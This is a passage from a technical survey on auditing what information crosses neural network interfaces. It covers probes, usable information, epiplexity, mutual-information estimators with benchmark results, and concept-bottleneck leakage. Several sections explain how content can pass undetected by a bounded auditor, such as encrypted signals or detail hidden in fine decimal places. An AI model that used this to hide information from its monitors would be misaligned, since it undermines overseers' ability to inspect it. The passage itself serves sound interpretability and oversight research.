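- **Online code.** Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next batch. They then retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The online code is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples, and the variational code is short if a simple probe is enough. The table compares results for ELMo's first layer, with description lengths from the variational code. The online code gave lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits, which are similar to the variational ones.

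| Source | Measurement | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Hewitt and Liang | Accuracy, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Voita and Titov | Accuracy, two hidden layers | 97.5% | 91.9% |
| Voita and Titov | Description length | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |

The accuracy of Voita and Titov's probe differed by less than 6 points between the real and random tags, but the random tags needed a description more than five times as long. The variational method, which removes neurons that a probe does not need, started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. On ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags needed a longer description (267 kilobits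 against 163).

Description length also gives a lower bound on the information, because the average number of bits per label that Alice saves, compared with the label's entropy, cannot exceed I(Y;Z). This bound is looser than the one from the best probe's loss because description length also counts the bits needed to convey the probe. The best probe's loss is therefore better for showing an auditor that information crosses, and description length is better for showing how hard that information is to learn to read.

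### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe, but they acknowledge that a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about BERT. This is because BERT gives different sentences different numbers, so its numbers carry exactly as much information about any label as the original text. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and that ease of extraction needs a proper definition.

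Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that depends on who is reading. They choose a class V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes or all programs that finish within a given time. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can achieve when they predict Y from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve without seeing Z. The usable information, which they call V-information, is

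I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. For any V, it is never negative, because the definition allows readers to ignore Z, and it is zero when Y and Z are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can change when Y and Z are swapped. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large primes but may be unable to recover them from the product.

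Mutual information and usable information can differ greatly, as encryption shows. Suppose a message is equally likely to order an attack or a retreat, and the sender encrypts it with a public-key system. Anyone with unlimited computing time could work out the text, so the mutual information between the encrypted message and the order is 1 bit. If V contains only programs that finish in a feasible time and do not have the secret key, none of them can do noticeably better than guessing, so the usable information is practically zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

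Computation can therefore increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. This can also happen inside a network. Suppose two concept scores, a and b, are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they differ exactly when the bird is over water. Together they carry 1 bit about whether the bird is over water. The best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear readers is zero. If the network adds a third score, the product ab, a linear probe can predict the answer perfectly, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the third score can be calculated from the other two.

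Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple class of readers whose log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, an estimate from N samples is probably within a known margin of the true value. The margin typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Because the margin limits underestimates as well as overestimates, an auditor who can find the best linear reader could certify that linear readers get at most, say, 0.05 bits about the water from the scores.

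This upper bound holds only for the chosen class of readers. It would apply to a label predictor with a single linear layer, but not to a deeper one. For large neural networks, even this restricted bound fails in practice, because training may not find the best reader in the class. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, acknowledge that they have to assume training finds the best reader when they use language models as readers.

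### Conditional probing

An auditor usually wants to know what information the scores contain beyond the intended concepts. Comparing the loss of a probe trained on the scores with that of a probe trained on a baseline can give a misleading answer. Suppose a network's values record the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on these values will do worse than a probe on the words alone. The comparison gives a negative number, even though the values provide the part of speech in the cases where the word alone doesn't determine it.

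Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Conditional probing* by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the network's values. The difference between the two probes' losses estimates the usable information that the values add to the baseline.

In a test on ELMo, with the input layer as the baseline and coarse part-of-speech tags as the label, separate probes suggested that the first layer after the input added 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the two layers was therefore information already available from the input layer. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the part-of-speech information that the input layer lacked also remained available in deeper layers than separate probes had suggested.

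For a concept bottleneck, the baseline would be the true concept labels C, but the result is not a guaranteed lower bound on I(Z;Y|C). With an ordinary probe, the auditor subtracts the loss from H(Y), which is known. Here the auditor needs H(Y|C) and has to estimate it with the loss of the probe on C, which can only overestimate it. If this baseline probe is poor, the scores will appear to add more information about Y than they do.

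In the example of the two scores that differ over water, suppose that a and b are the true concepts and the network passes on a, b and their product. A linear probe on the concepts has a loss of 1 bit, and a linear probe that also sees the product has a loss of almost zero. Conditional probing therefore gives an estimate of one full bit of information beyond the concepts, although the network computed all three scores from the concepts alone. The auditor can reduce this error by making the baseline probe as powerful as possible. If there are only a few combinations of concepts, the auditor can instead estimate H(Y|C) from a table of frequencies.

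### Epiplexity

Probes and usable information both require the auditor to choose a label. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a quantity that does not. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. From these they pick the program P that minimizes

length of P in bits + average of log₂ (1/P(X)).

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, S_T, which measures the patterns that a reader with limited computing time can learn. The second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what remains unpredictable to that reader.

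A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every outcome the same probability. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator resembles coin tosses for any reader limited to polynomial time. The page of 3,000 digits generated from a 128-bit seed, for example, has a time-bounded entropy of nearly 10,000 bits.

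They also trained language models to predict the results of simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. One rule produced a regular pattern that the models learned at once, so both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were low. Another produced results that the models never learned to predict, so only the time-bounded entropy was high. With a third rule, the models kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high.

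Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method plots the loss during training and takes the area between this curve and the final loss as the estimate. If the loss falls steadily from 4 to 2 bits per token (a word or part of a word) over the first million tokens and then stays level, the area is 1 million bits.

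This method is quick but not rigorous. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and sums the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two over all training steps. At each step, the divergence is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the next piece of training data to someone who already has the student. The total is the length of an explicit code for the trained student. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick one. The quick estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

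Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to help choose training data, but an auditor could also apply it to a record of the values that cross an interface. A high estimate would suggest that these values contain complicated patterns, even if nobody had thought of a label to probe for. The auditor could use such estimates to decide where to look more closely.

A low epiplexity estimate would not show that little information is being passed. Encrypted messages have almost no epiplexity for a reader without the key, and even an unencrypted signal can have very little. For example, a very short program can describe the soft wing score that is 0.1 higher whenever the bird is over water, yet that score passes a full bit about the background of every photograph. Epiplexity is closer to the size of a codebook than to the number of bits sent with it. Time-bounded entropy is more relevant to the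 number of bits sent. It is a cross-entropy, so it gives an upper bound on that number for a deterministic interface with finitely many values.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

A probe may find information that has no effect on what the network does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find a street doesn't use that information. Yetman therefore treats carrying information about a property as only one of four conditions for representing it. The system must also be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the internal state must play a causal role in that behaviour.

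Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing (summarised in Truong 2026, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*). They trained a linear probe to predict a property, erased the directions in the network's values that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes. They then let the network continue from the altered values and measured how its behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any removal may do some damage. They concluded that how well a probe predicts a property is not correlated with how important the property is to the network's task.

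Repeatedly removing information with linear probes may leave some that a nonlinear reader can still use. Removing only one direction is weaker still, because the network may carry the same property in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction does not test whether a network needs the information.

An auditor who only wants to know what information crosses an interface does not need to show that the network uses it, because unused information still counts towards the total and further training could lead the receiving module to use it. A claim that the information influences the network's decisions requires evidence from interventions like those of Elazar and colleagues.

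A high probe score may also reflect something obvious in the input and not anything that the network worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each score with two others. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and calculates the share of it that the probe recovers:

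(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to four published studies of language models. In one, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Classifiers that counted short sequences of words in the conversations achieved 92% to 98%, so the probes showed little beyond what was plain from the text. Another study used probes to predict whether statements were true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, while a classifier given only the text was 49% accurate, so the probes closed 94% of the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and 100%.

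When the data change, a probe can explain less of the variance in a quantity because the ceiling has fallen, even if the network represents the quantity as well as before. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the share of the variance that the probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about the total precision. The probe's share of the headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

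A high floor weakens the claim that a network computed something, but not a lower bound on information. If a conversation makes a user's age obvious and a probe can predict the age from the activations, the activations carry that information. Garg also notes that headroom does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

### When the receiving module reads better than the probe

The result of a probe can depend even on how the auditor labels the squares of a game board. Garg compared two published results for a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe that predicted whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move, a linear probe was right 99% of the time. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other,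 but a linear probe cannot, because the conversion depends on a combination of the turn and the square. An auditor who had tried only the first set of labels would have greatly underestimated the information the network carried.

The module that receives the values may be better at using them than a probe is. Developers often train it together with the module that sends them, so the sender can learn a code that suits this receiver. The receiver may also have more layers than the probe and have trained on far more examples. The auditor can narrow the gap by starting from a copy of the receiving module and training it to predict the chosen label. This may give a higher lower bound, but the result is still a lower bound and covers only the labels that the auditor tries.

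Further training can also improve a reader. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a language model, saved at different points in its training. Both answered 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly. After the same further training, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Each question already determined its answer, so the mutual information between them could not have increased. The second version became much better at using that information, an improvement that its original score did not predict.

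People who inspect an interface are also limited readers, whether they read its messages directly or use a tool that turns activations into text. Frey and Ethayarajh compared what people and machines could use in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They asked a language model to decide whether to select each product, and trained other models to predict its decisions from the listings. After the release of ChatGPT, the information these models could use about the decisions rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, Frey and Ethayarajh found little or no change in the information people could use.

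## Estimators built since the theorem and how far they reach

McAllester and Stratos's limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Several newer estimators assume something about the distribution, which lets them return much larger values that are often close to the truth on suitable data. Before using one, an auditor has to consider whether its assumption holds for the interface and how the estimate will behave if it doesn't.

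### Densities that the auditor knows

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, measured how much the activity of large groups of brain cells reveals about which of 32 stimuli an animal is receiving. If each cell is either active or silent, 100 cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses, far too many to count. Li and colleagues assumed that, for a given stimulus x, the cells fire independently of one another. The probability p(z|x) of a whole response z is then the product of the single cells' probabilities, which repeated presentations of the stimulus reveal. The rest is simple:

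1. Draw a stimulus x, then draw a response z from p(z|x).
2. Average p(z|x′) over all 32 stimuli x′ to get p(z), and record ln [p(z|x)/p(z)].
3. Repeat this, say 10,000 times, and average the results.

The random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, and only a modest number of draws was needed even for thousands of cells. The weak point is the assumption of independence. A model built on it reproduced the correlations between cells in a mouse's visual cortex well when the mouse saw striped patterns, and 63 of those cells were enough to halve the uncertainty about the pattern. In a salamander's retina the model missed strong correlations, so the figure for the retina is less reliable.

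A neural network avoids this weak point if it computes a clean value for each neuron and then adds independent Gaussian noise of a fixed size, because p(z|x) is then exactly a product of Gaussians. An auditor who treats a fixed set of photographs as the whole population can follow the same three steps without fitting any model, leaving only sampling error.

If the photographs are a sample from some wider source, the auditor no longer knows p(z) but can still estimate lower and upper bounds on the information. For each z, the auditor estimates p(z) by averaging p(z|x′) over K sampled photographs. If the average includes the photograph that produced z, the resulting estimate of the information is on average no higher than the true value, and if it leaves that photograph out, the estimate is on average no lower. The lower estimate is InfoNCE with the known density in place of a trained critic,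 so it also cannot exceed ln K. The two estimates are close when many photographs produce overlapping values of z, and far apart when the noise is so small that hardly any do.

Knowing the density helps most with upper bounds on the number of bits that cross. It does not remove the limit on certified lower bounds, because the argument about a fixed collection of photographs does not change the network and so also applies to noisy networks. To certify a higher lower bound, the auditor must also know the distribution of the inputs, as an experimenter who chooses the stimuli does.

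### Shared structure with few dimensions

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, assume that the information X and Y share depends on a few hidden variables, even if X and Y each have hundreds of coordinates. In their main test, ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables shared 4 bits, and fixed random networks expanded each side into 500 numbers. A neural estimator with their corrections gave very nearly 4 bits from only 256 samples. The nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues gave between 1.0 and 1.8 bits from 256 samples, and less than 3 bits from 16,384.

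The estimator's success depends on the number of hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs of variables, the estimator found only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. Each of the 500 pairs shares only 0.008 bits, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.11, and correlations that weak are hard to distinguish from chance. By an approximate argument, the number of samples needed just to detect the information grows with the square of the number of hidden variables.

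Their protocol adds checks that most neural estimators lack:

1. Train a critic that reduces x and y to k numbers each before comparing them. Raise k until the estimate stops rising.
2. During training, keep testing the critic on held-out samples. Find the moment when the held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the *training* samples at that moment.
3. Divide the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts, and repeat the estimate on each part.
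4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they lie close to a straight line, extend it back to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data. If they curve too much, report that the estimate is unreliable.

The second step uses the training value, although researchers normally distrust results on training data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is usually too low, and in their experiments the training value was closer to the truth. However, an auditor cannot use a training value to support a high-confidence lower bound, as they can with a held-out InfoNCE value.

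On pairs of noisy 784-pixel images that shared only the identity of a digit, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of 3.32. On pairs of 25-dimensional Gaussian variables twisted into spirals, which shared 1.02 nats, it gave 0.97 ± 0.24, while plain InfoNCE gave 0.70. The protocol had to be changed further for larger values. At 8 bits, SMILE badly overestimated the shared information as the amount of data grew. It became accurate when Abdelaleem and colleagues made the critic's reduced numbers random and penalised them for carrying too much detail about individual samples.

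Other methods compress the data first and then apply a standard estimator. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot increase the mutual information and may greatly reduce it. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that compressing X and Y separately can discard a faint signal they share, because each is compressed without reference to the other.

### Densities that a network can learn

Generative estimators assume that a neural network can learn the distributions well enough. The simplest use a normalizing flow, a network that is one-to-one by construction and reshapes each variable into a standard form such as a Gaussian. Because the network is one-to-one, the mutual information doesn't change, and it can be computed from the correlations between the reshaped variables if they are *jointly* Gaussian. They may not be, even when each is Gaussian on its own. For example, if X is Gaussian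 and Z is X with a randomly chosen sign, both are already Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives 0 nats even though Z determines X up to its sign. More flexible flow methods allow other kinds of dependence, but as Foresti and colleagues explain, a family of distributions broad enough to fit any dependence makes the information hard to compute.

Diffusion models avoid choosing such a family. They learn to remove noise, and the best possible guess at the noise in a data point reveals the score, which is the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the density rises fastest. MINDE, a diffusion estimator from 2024, turns scores into mutual information. A slightly simplified version works like this:

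1. Take a true pair (x, z) and add Gaussian noise of variance t to every coordinate of x, with t chosen at random.
2. Train a network to predict the noise from the noisy x. In some rounds the network also receives z, and in others it receives a blank.
3. After training, divide each prediction by −√t to get a score. Subtract the score computed without z from the score computed with z, and square the length of the difference.
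4. Average this square over many pairs at each noise level, add up the averages over all levels from a tiny t₀ to a large T, and halve the total. The result is the estimate in nats.

If z is independent of x, receiving it does not change the best prediction, and the total is zero. For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the average square at noise level t is 1/(1 − r² + t) − 1/(1 + t). Half the area under this curve from t = 0 to infinity is −½ ln(1 − r²), the exact mutual information.

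One version of MINDE, MINDE-C, adds noise to one variable only. A second version, MINDE-J, models both variables jointly. InfoBridge, another recent method, replaces MINDE's scores with the average directions of random paths that have fixed end points. Its formula is exact, so all its error comes from imperfect learning.

MINDE never averages an exponential, so it avoids the extreme variance of MINE and NWJ. Foresti and colleagues prove that if the scores change no faster than a fixed rate, the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows in proportion to the number of coordinates of X, and more slowly than the information. But the learning errors do not necessarily cancel. When X and Z are independent, any mismatch between the two predictions adds to the estimate, because the differences are squared.

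### Learning to estimate from examples

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) estimate mutual information with a trained network instead of a formula. They generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each containing between 10 and 500 samples, and trained the network to take a whole dataset as input and output the value. A network trained this way to minimise squared error should return the average true value among the training distributions that could have produced the data, weighted by how likely each one is.

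The training distributions thus take the place of an explicit assumption. For example, 500 samples from a Gaussian distribution usually look the same as 500 samples from a fixed collection of 4 million points drawn from that Gaussian. But when pairs are sampled from the collection, the mutual information between their two parts cannot exceed about 15 nats. MIST's training data contained no such collections, so the network will give the Gaussian estimate in both cases.

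On new datasets of 300 to 500 samples from familiar families of distributions, MIST had a mean squared error of 0.28, against 27 for the nearest-neighbour method. On unfamiliar families, MIST's mean squared error rose to 8.8, a typical error of about 3 nats. The nearest-neighbour method scored 43 there, but a simple method based only on linear correlations scored 12, so MIST lost most of its advantage over the linear method.

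A second version of MIST also predicts upper and lower limits for the true value. The upper limits failed 4.3% of the time on familiar families and 27.5% on unfamiliar ones. MIST failed Song and Ermon's consistency tests for data processing and additivity, and it cannot return values outside its training range. As a safeguard, Gritsai and colleagues measure how far a dataset lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. This distance predicted the size of the error fairly well (rank correlation 0.69) and the reliability of the intervals less well (−0.33).

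### The 2026 benchmark

In July 2026 Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. They separated two sources of difficulty, the shape of each variable's distribution and the dependence between the variables. The copula is the dependence that remains after rescaling each variable to a uniform distribution, and it alone determines the mutual information.

Half of the benchmark starts from a copula with known mutual information and then transforms each variable. The other half pairs real images to produce a chosen dependence. For example, the researchers draw two correlated brightness levels and scale two different digit images to match them. The images then share exactly as much information as the brightness levels.

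The benchmark tested InfoNCE, MINE, NWJ, both versions of MINDE and two nearest-neighbour methods, KSG (by Kraskov and colleagues) and a weighted variant called WKL. Giulio Franzese and Pietro Michiardi, who took part in the benchmark, had also helped build MINDE.

In the most demanding synthetic test, 64 independent pairs shared 2 nats each, for a total of 128. Each estimator received 100,000 samples. The table gives the average estimate over ten runs, in nats.

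| Estimator | Gaussian | Uniform, same copula | Smoothed uniform | Log-gamma-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| MINE | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| NWJ | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| KSG | 5.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| WKL | 60.7 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 138.1 |
| MINDE-C | 99.6 | 50.1 | 82.4 | 71.7 |
| MINDE-J | 103.1 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 287.5 |

InfoNCE stopped at the ceiling for batches of 512. Only MINDE-C gave large values for all four distributions without overshooting. WKL's values had a standard deviation of about 20 nats between runs, so its 138.1 was probably luck.

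The Gaussian and uniform columns have the same copula and therefore the same kind of dependence, yet MINDE-C recovered about 100 nats from the Gaussian data and 50 from the uniform data. Foresti and colleagues attribute the gap to the sharp edges of the uniform distribution, where the score changes abruptly. Rescaling each coordinate would turn the uniform data back into Gaussian data, so two auditors who scaled the same interface differently could report estimates that differ by a factor of two.

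Small samples produced the opposite error in MINDE-C. With four pairs that shared 8 nats in total, its estimate was 360 nats from 100 Gaussian samples and 29 from 1,000, and it came close to the true value only at about 10,000. MINE's average estimates were too low but stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 nats at every sample size.

The nearest-neighbour methods did best on simple data with one to three dimensions and needed the least computation. For a log-gamma-exponential distribution with 10 nats of mutual information and 10,000 samples, WKL was wrong by 1.1 nats and MINE by 4.4. Every estimator did worse when Foresti and colleagues used trained flows to bend Gaussian variables into shapes such as interlocking half-moons. At 10 nats, MINE's error was 7.0 nats on the half-moons and 3.9 on plain Gaussian data.

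On raw images of handwritten digits, four of the seven methods gave no result. InfoNCE and both nearest-neighbour methods ran out of time, and MINDE-J was numerically unstable. The table lists the errors of the other three methods, in nats, for pairs that shared a digit and for pairs with correlated brightness.

| Estimator | Same digit, true value 1.0 | Same digit, true value 2.3 | Brightness, true value 2 | Brightness, true value 5 |
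|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 2.30 |
| NWJ | 0.74 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 3.49 |
| MINDE-C | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The raw colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were too hard for the estimators, and those that use a critic failed completely. Foresti and colleagues then used a trained image network to reduce each photograph to 16 features, and paired photographs of the same class. On these features, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE had errors of at most 0.03 nats, and KSG at most 0.01. With 512 features, the three critic methods still had errors of at most 0.05, but both versions of MINDE failed. MINDE has to model every detail of the features, including details that the two photographs don't share, which a critic can ignore.

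The researchers conclude that compressing data first is worthwhile even for neural estimators. This is sound when the compressor keeps the shared information. Here the photographs shared only their class, and networks of this kind are good at separating classes. But an auditor looking for unintended content does not know what the compressor has to keep.

### Is there a cap at ln N?

Foresti and colleagues also argue that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimate from N samples can exceed ln N. In their example, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal cells. X is a random point and Y is the number of the cell containing it, so the information between X and Y is ln n. N samples fall in at most N different cells, so an estimate based on cell frequencies cannot exceed ln N.

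The example does not show that every estimator obeys this cap. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely cells and 10,000 samples. About five pairs of samples will fall in the same cell. From that count, an observer can estimate that there are roughly 10 million cells, which gives an entropy of 16.1 nats, even though ln N is only 9.2. The calculation does not require the cells to be equally likely, since it tends to underestimate the entropy when they are not. It does require Y to be a function of X, which an auditor can know about a deterministic network.

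The benchmark's own results also conflict with the cap. For 100,000 samples, ln N is 11.5 nats, but on Gaussian data MINDE-C reported 99.6 and WKL, a general-purpose method that assumes no particular family of distributions, reported 60.7. Both methods rely on smoothness, so they are arguably not free of assumptions. But if any method that passes ln N counts as making an assumption, the cap holds only by definition.

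A weaker version is correct. If an estimator were accurate to within 1 nat with high confidence on every distribution, subtracting 1 nat from its estimate would give a distribution-free lower bound, which McAllester and Stratos show cannot exceed 2 ln N + 5 for N samples. The number of samples needed for guaranteed accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the information, as Foresti and colleagues say. The theorem does not prevent an estimator from returning a value above this limit, but a sample cannot guarantee that the information is that high.

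### Why estimates level off

Generative estimators did well on 128 nats spread over 64 pairs, but every method fell short when one to three pairs shared 10 nats. For Gaussian data with 10,000 samples, the errors at 10 nats ranged from 1.9 for MINDE-J to 4.6 for NWJ. A shortage of samples cannot fully explain these errors, because the information between Gaussian variables depends only on their correlations, which are easy to estimate. Foresti and colleagues identify other barriers.

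**Numerical instability.** For a single pair of Gaussian variables with correlation r, a small error in r changes the mutual information by about r/(1 − r²) times that error. This factor grows like e²ᴵ, where I is the mutual information in nats. At r = 0.999999, the information is 6.56 nats. If r falls by a millionth, the information drops by 0.35 nats, and if r rises by a millionth, the information becomes infinite. Foresti and colleagues note that several estimates levelled off near 6.56 nats, and that rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are roughly as large as these changes in r.

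Sampling error matters less here than the formula implies. The usual error of a measured correlation is about (1 − r²)/√N, which cancels the formula's large factor, 1/(1 − r²), and leaves an error of about r/√N in the estimated information. With 10,000 samples that is at most about 0.01 nats, however strong the correlation. Errors that do not shrink as r approaches 1, such as those from rounding or the imperfect fit of a trained network, are the more serious problem.

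Mutual information is hard to estimate when the logarithm it averages, ln [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))], varies widely. Suppose an interface sends one fixed signal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of a billion messages at random. The logarithm is 0.1 nats for the fixed signal and 23 nats for a message, so the average is 2.4 nats with a standard deviation of 6.9. Even an auditor who knew the ratio exactly would typically be off by 0.7 nats after 100 samples. Trained estimators do worse, since they tend not to learn the rare part. On a distribution of this type with 10 nats of mutual information, all seven estimators tested underestimated or missed the true value by between 3.6 and 6.9 nats. An auditor might particularly want to catch an interface that normally carries little and occasionally carries a lot.

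A diffusion estimator loses fine detail because it has to start from a small amount of noise, t₀, without which the scores can become infinitely steep. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10.0 nats. If MINDE-C starts at a noise variance of 0.0001, which is a standard deviation of 1% of the variable's own, only 4.6 nats remain to be measured. A smaller t₀ recovers more, but the network must learn steeper scores. Without noise, the steepness is about 55 for a Gaussian pair with 2 nats and about 500 million for one with 10 nats. This is why 64 pairs with 2 nats each were manageable but a single pair with 10 nats was not.

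### Using these estimators on activations

An auditor can fully justify only one of the four assumptions, the known density, and only if the network adds the noise whenever it runs. The assumption of few hidden variables is plausible for a narrow interface, or when the question concerns a simple property such as the digit in an image, but less plausible for everything that a wide layer carries about a photograph. Smooth densities are doubtful for ReLU layers, which set many activations to exactly zero and so produce spikes that no smooth density can match. Resemblance to MIST's training data is also doubtful, because those datasets had at most 32 dimensions, and Gritsai and colleagues name discrete and highly structured data as cases where MIST may fail.

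An ordinary deterministic layer poses a more basic problem for MINDE. If a Gaussian activation is copied without noise, the true information is infinite, but MINDE-C returns about ½ ln(1/t₀) nats, where t₀ sets the starting noise, even if it learns the scores perfectly. This gives 4.6 nats for t₀ = 0.0001 and 6.9 nats for t₀ = 0.000001. The starting noise acts like the bin width in a binned estimate, so the estimate depends on the auditor's settings as much as on the network.

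Good benchmark scores do not show how accurate an estimator will be on activations, because nobody knows the true value there. The benchmark's designers could tell that MINDE-C missed about 60% of the information in the uniform data only because they had chosen the true value. Gritsai and colleagues suggest using flows to make synthetic data resemble a target domain, such as images or text, while keeping the known value. An auditor could do the same to imitate activations. But a flow applied to each side reproduces the shape of each variable's distribution and leaves the copula unchanged, so the test would still use whatever dependence its designer picked.

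The checks of Abdelaleem and colleagues don't require knowing the true value. Repeating the estimate on subsets of the data reveals errors that change with the sample size, and on the digit images it showed that using fewer than about 4,000 pairs would make the estimate too low. Raising k reveals a critic that is too narrow. On the spiral data, the check for curvature also detected a critic that was too small, and a larger one improved the estimate.

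Subsampling does not reveal errors that stay the same at every sample size. An InfoNCE estimate at its ceiling is perfectly stable, so the protocol includes a comparison with the logarithm of the batch size. No such comparison exists for information that the critic cannot find. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that no general-purpose estimator will recover information that lies in details too fine for the full dataset to resolve. If a critic trained on all the data misses the signal about the background in the fifth decimal place of a wing score, it will also miss it on each half and each tenth. The reported value will then be a full bit too low, even though the points lie on a straight line and the error bars are narrow.

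## Scoring leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model comes with a list of the concepts its scores are supposed to represent, which most interfaces between parts of a network lack. An auditor with the true concept labels can compare them with the scores to look for leakage, the information in the scores beyond those concepts. Several research groups have tried to summarize this comparison in a single number.

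### The discovery of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised the problem in their 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect one of a network's outputs. If a score for wing colour depends only on the wing, its map should highlight the wing. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the maps as showing that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features.

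Mahinpei and colleagues recount that the scores also carried more information than the concepts when developers trained the concept network g and the label predictor f jointly, to reduce errors in both the concepts and the label. In joint training, g can reduce the label error by passing on anything that helps f. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training g without the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment showed that this is not enough, because the two scores revealed parity even though the concept network had not been trained on parity.

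A stricter remedy is to train f separately, on the true concept labels. Those labels contain no hidden code, so f cannot learn to use one. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that this lowers accuracy, because the two parts cannot adapt to each other. Separate training also leaves the extra information in the scores, where another model might use it.

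### Comparing the scores with the true labels

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues define two leakage scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Write C_i for the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i for the model's score and Y for the class the model has to predict. Apart from scaling, concept-task leakage is the average over all concepts of

I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y),

which is how much more the score reveals about the class than the true label does. Inter-concept leakage is the average over all pairs of concepts of

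I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j) − I(C_i;C_j),

which is how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true labels do. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different version of the second score, which asks whether the score for one concept reveals more about the true label of another than it should.

Each term involves only two variables, so an auditor can estimate it from far fewer samples than estimating the information in all the scores together would require. Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores predict well how a model behaves when a user corrects its concepts.

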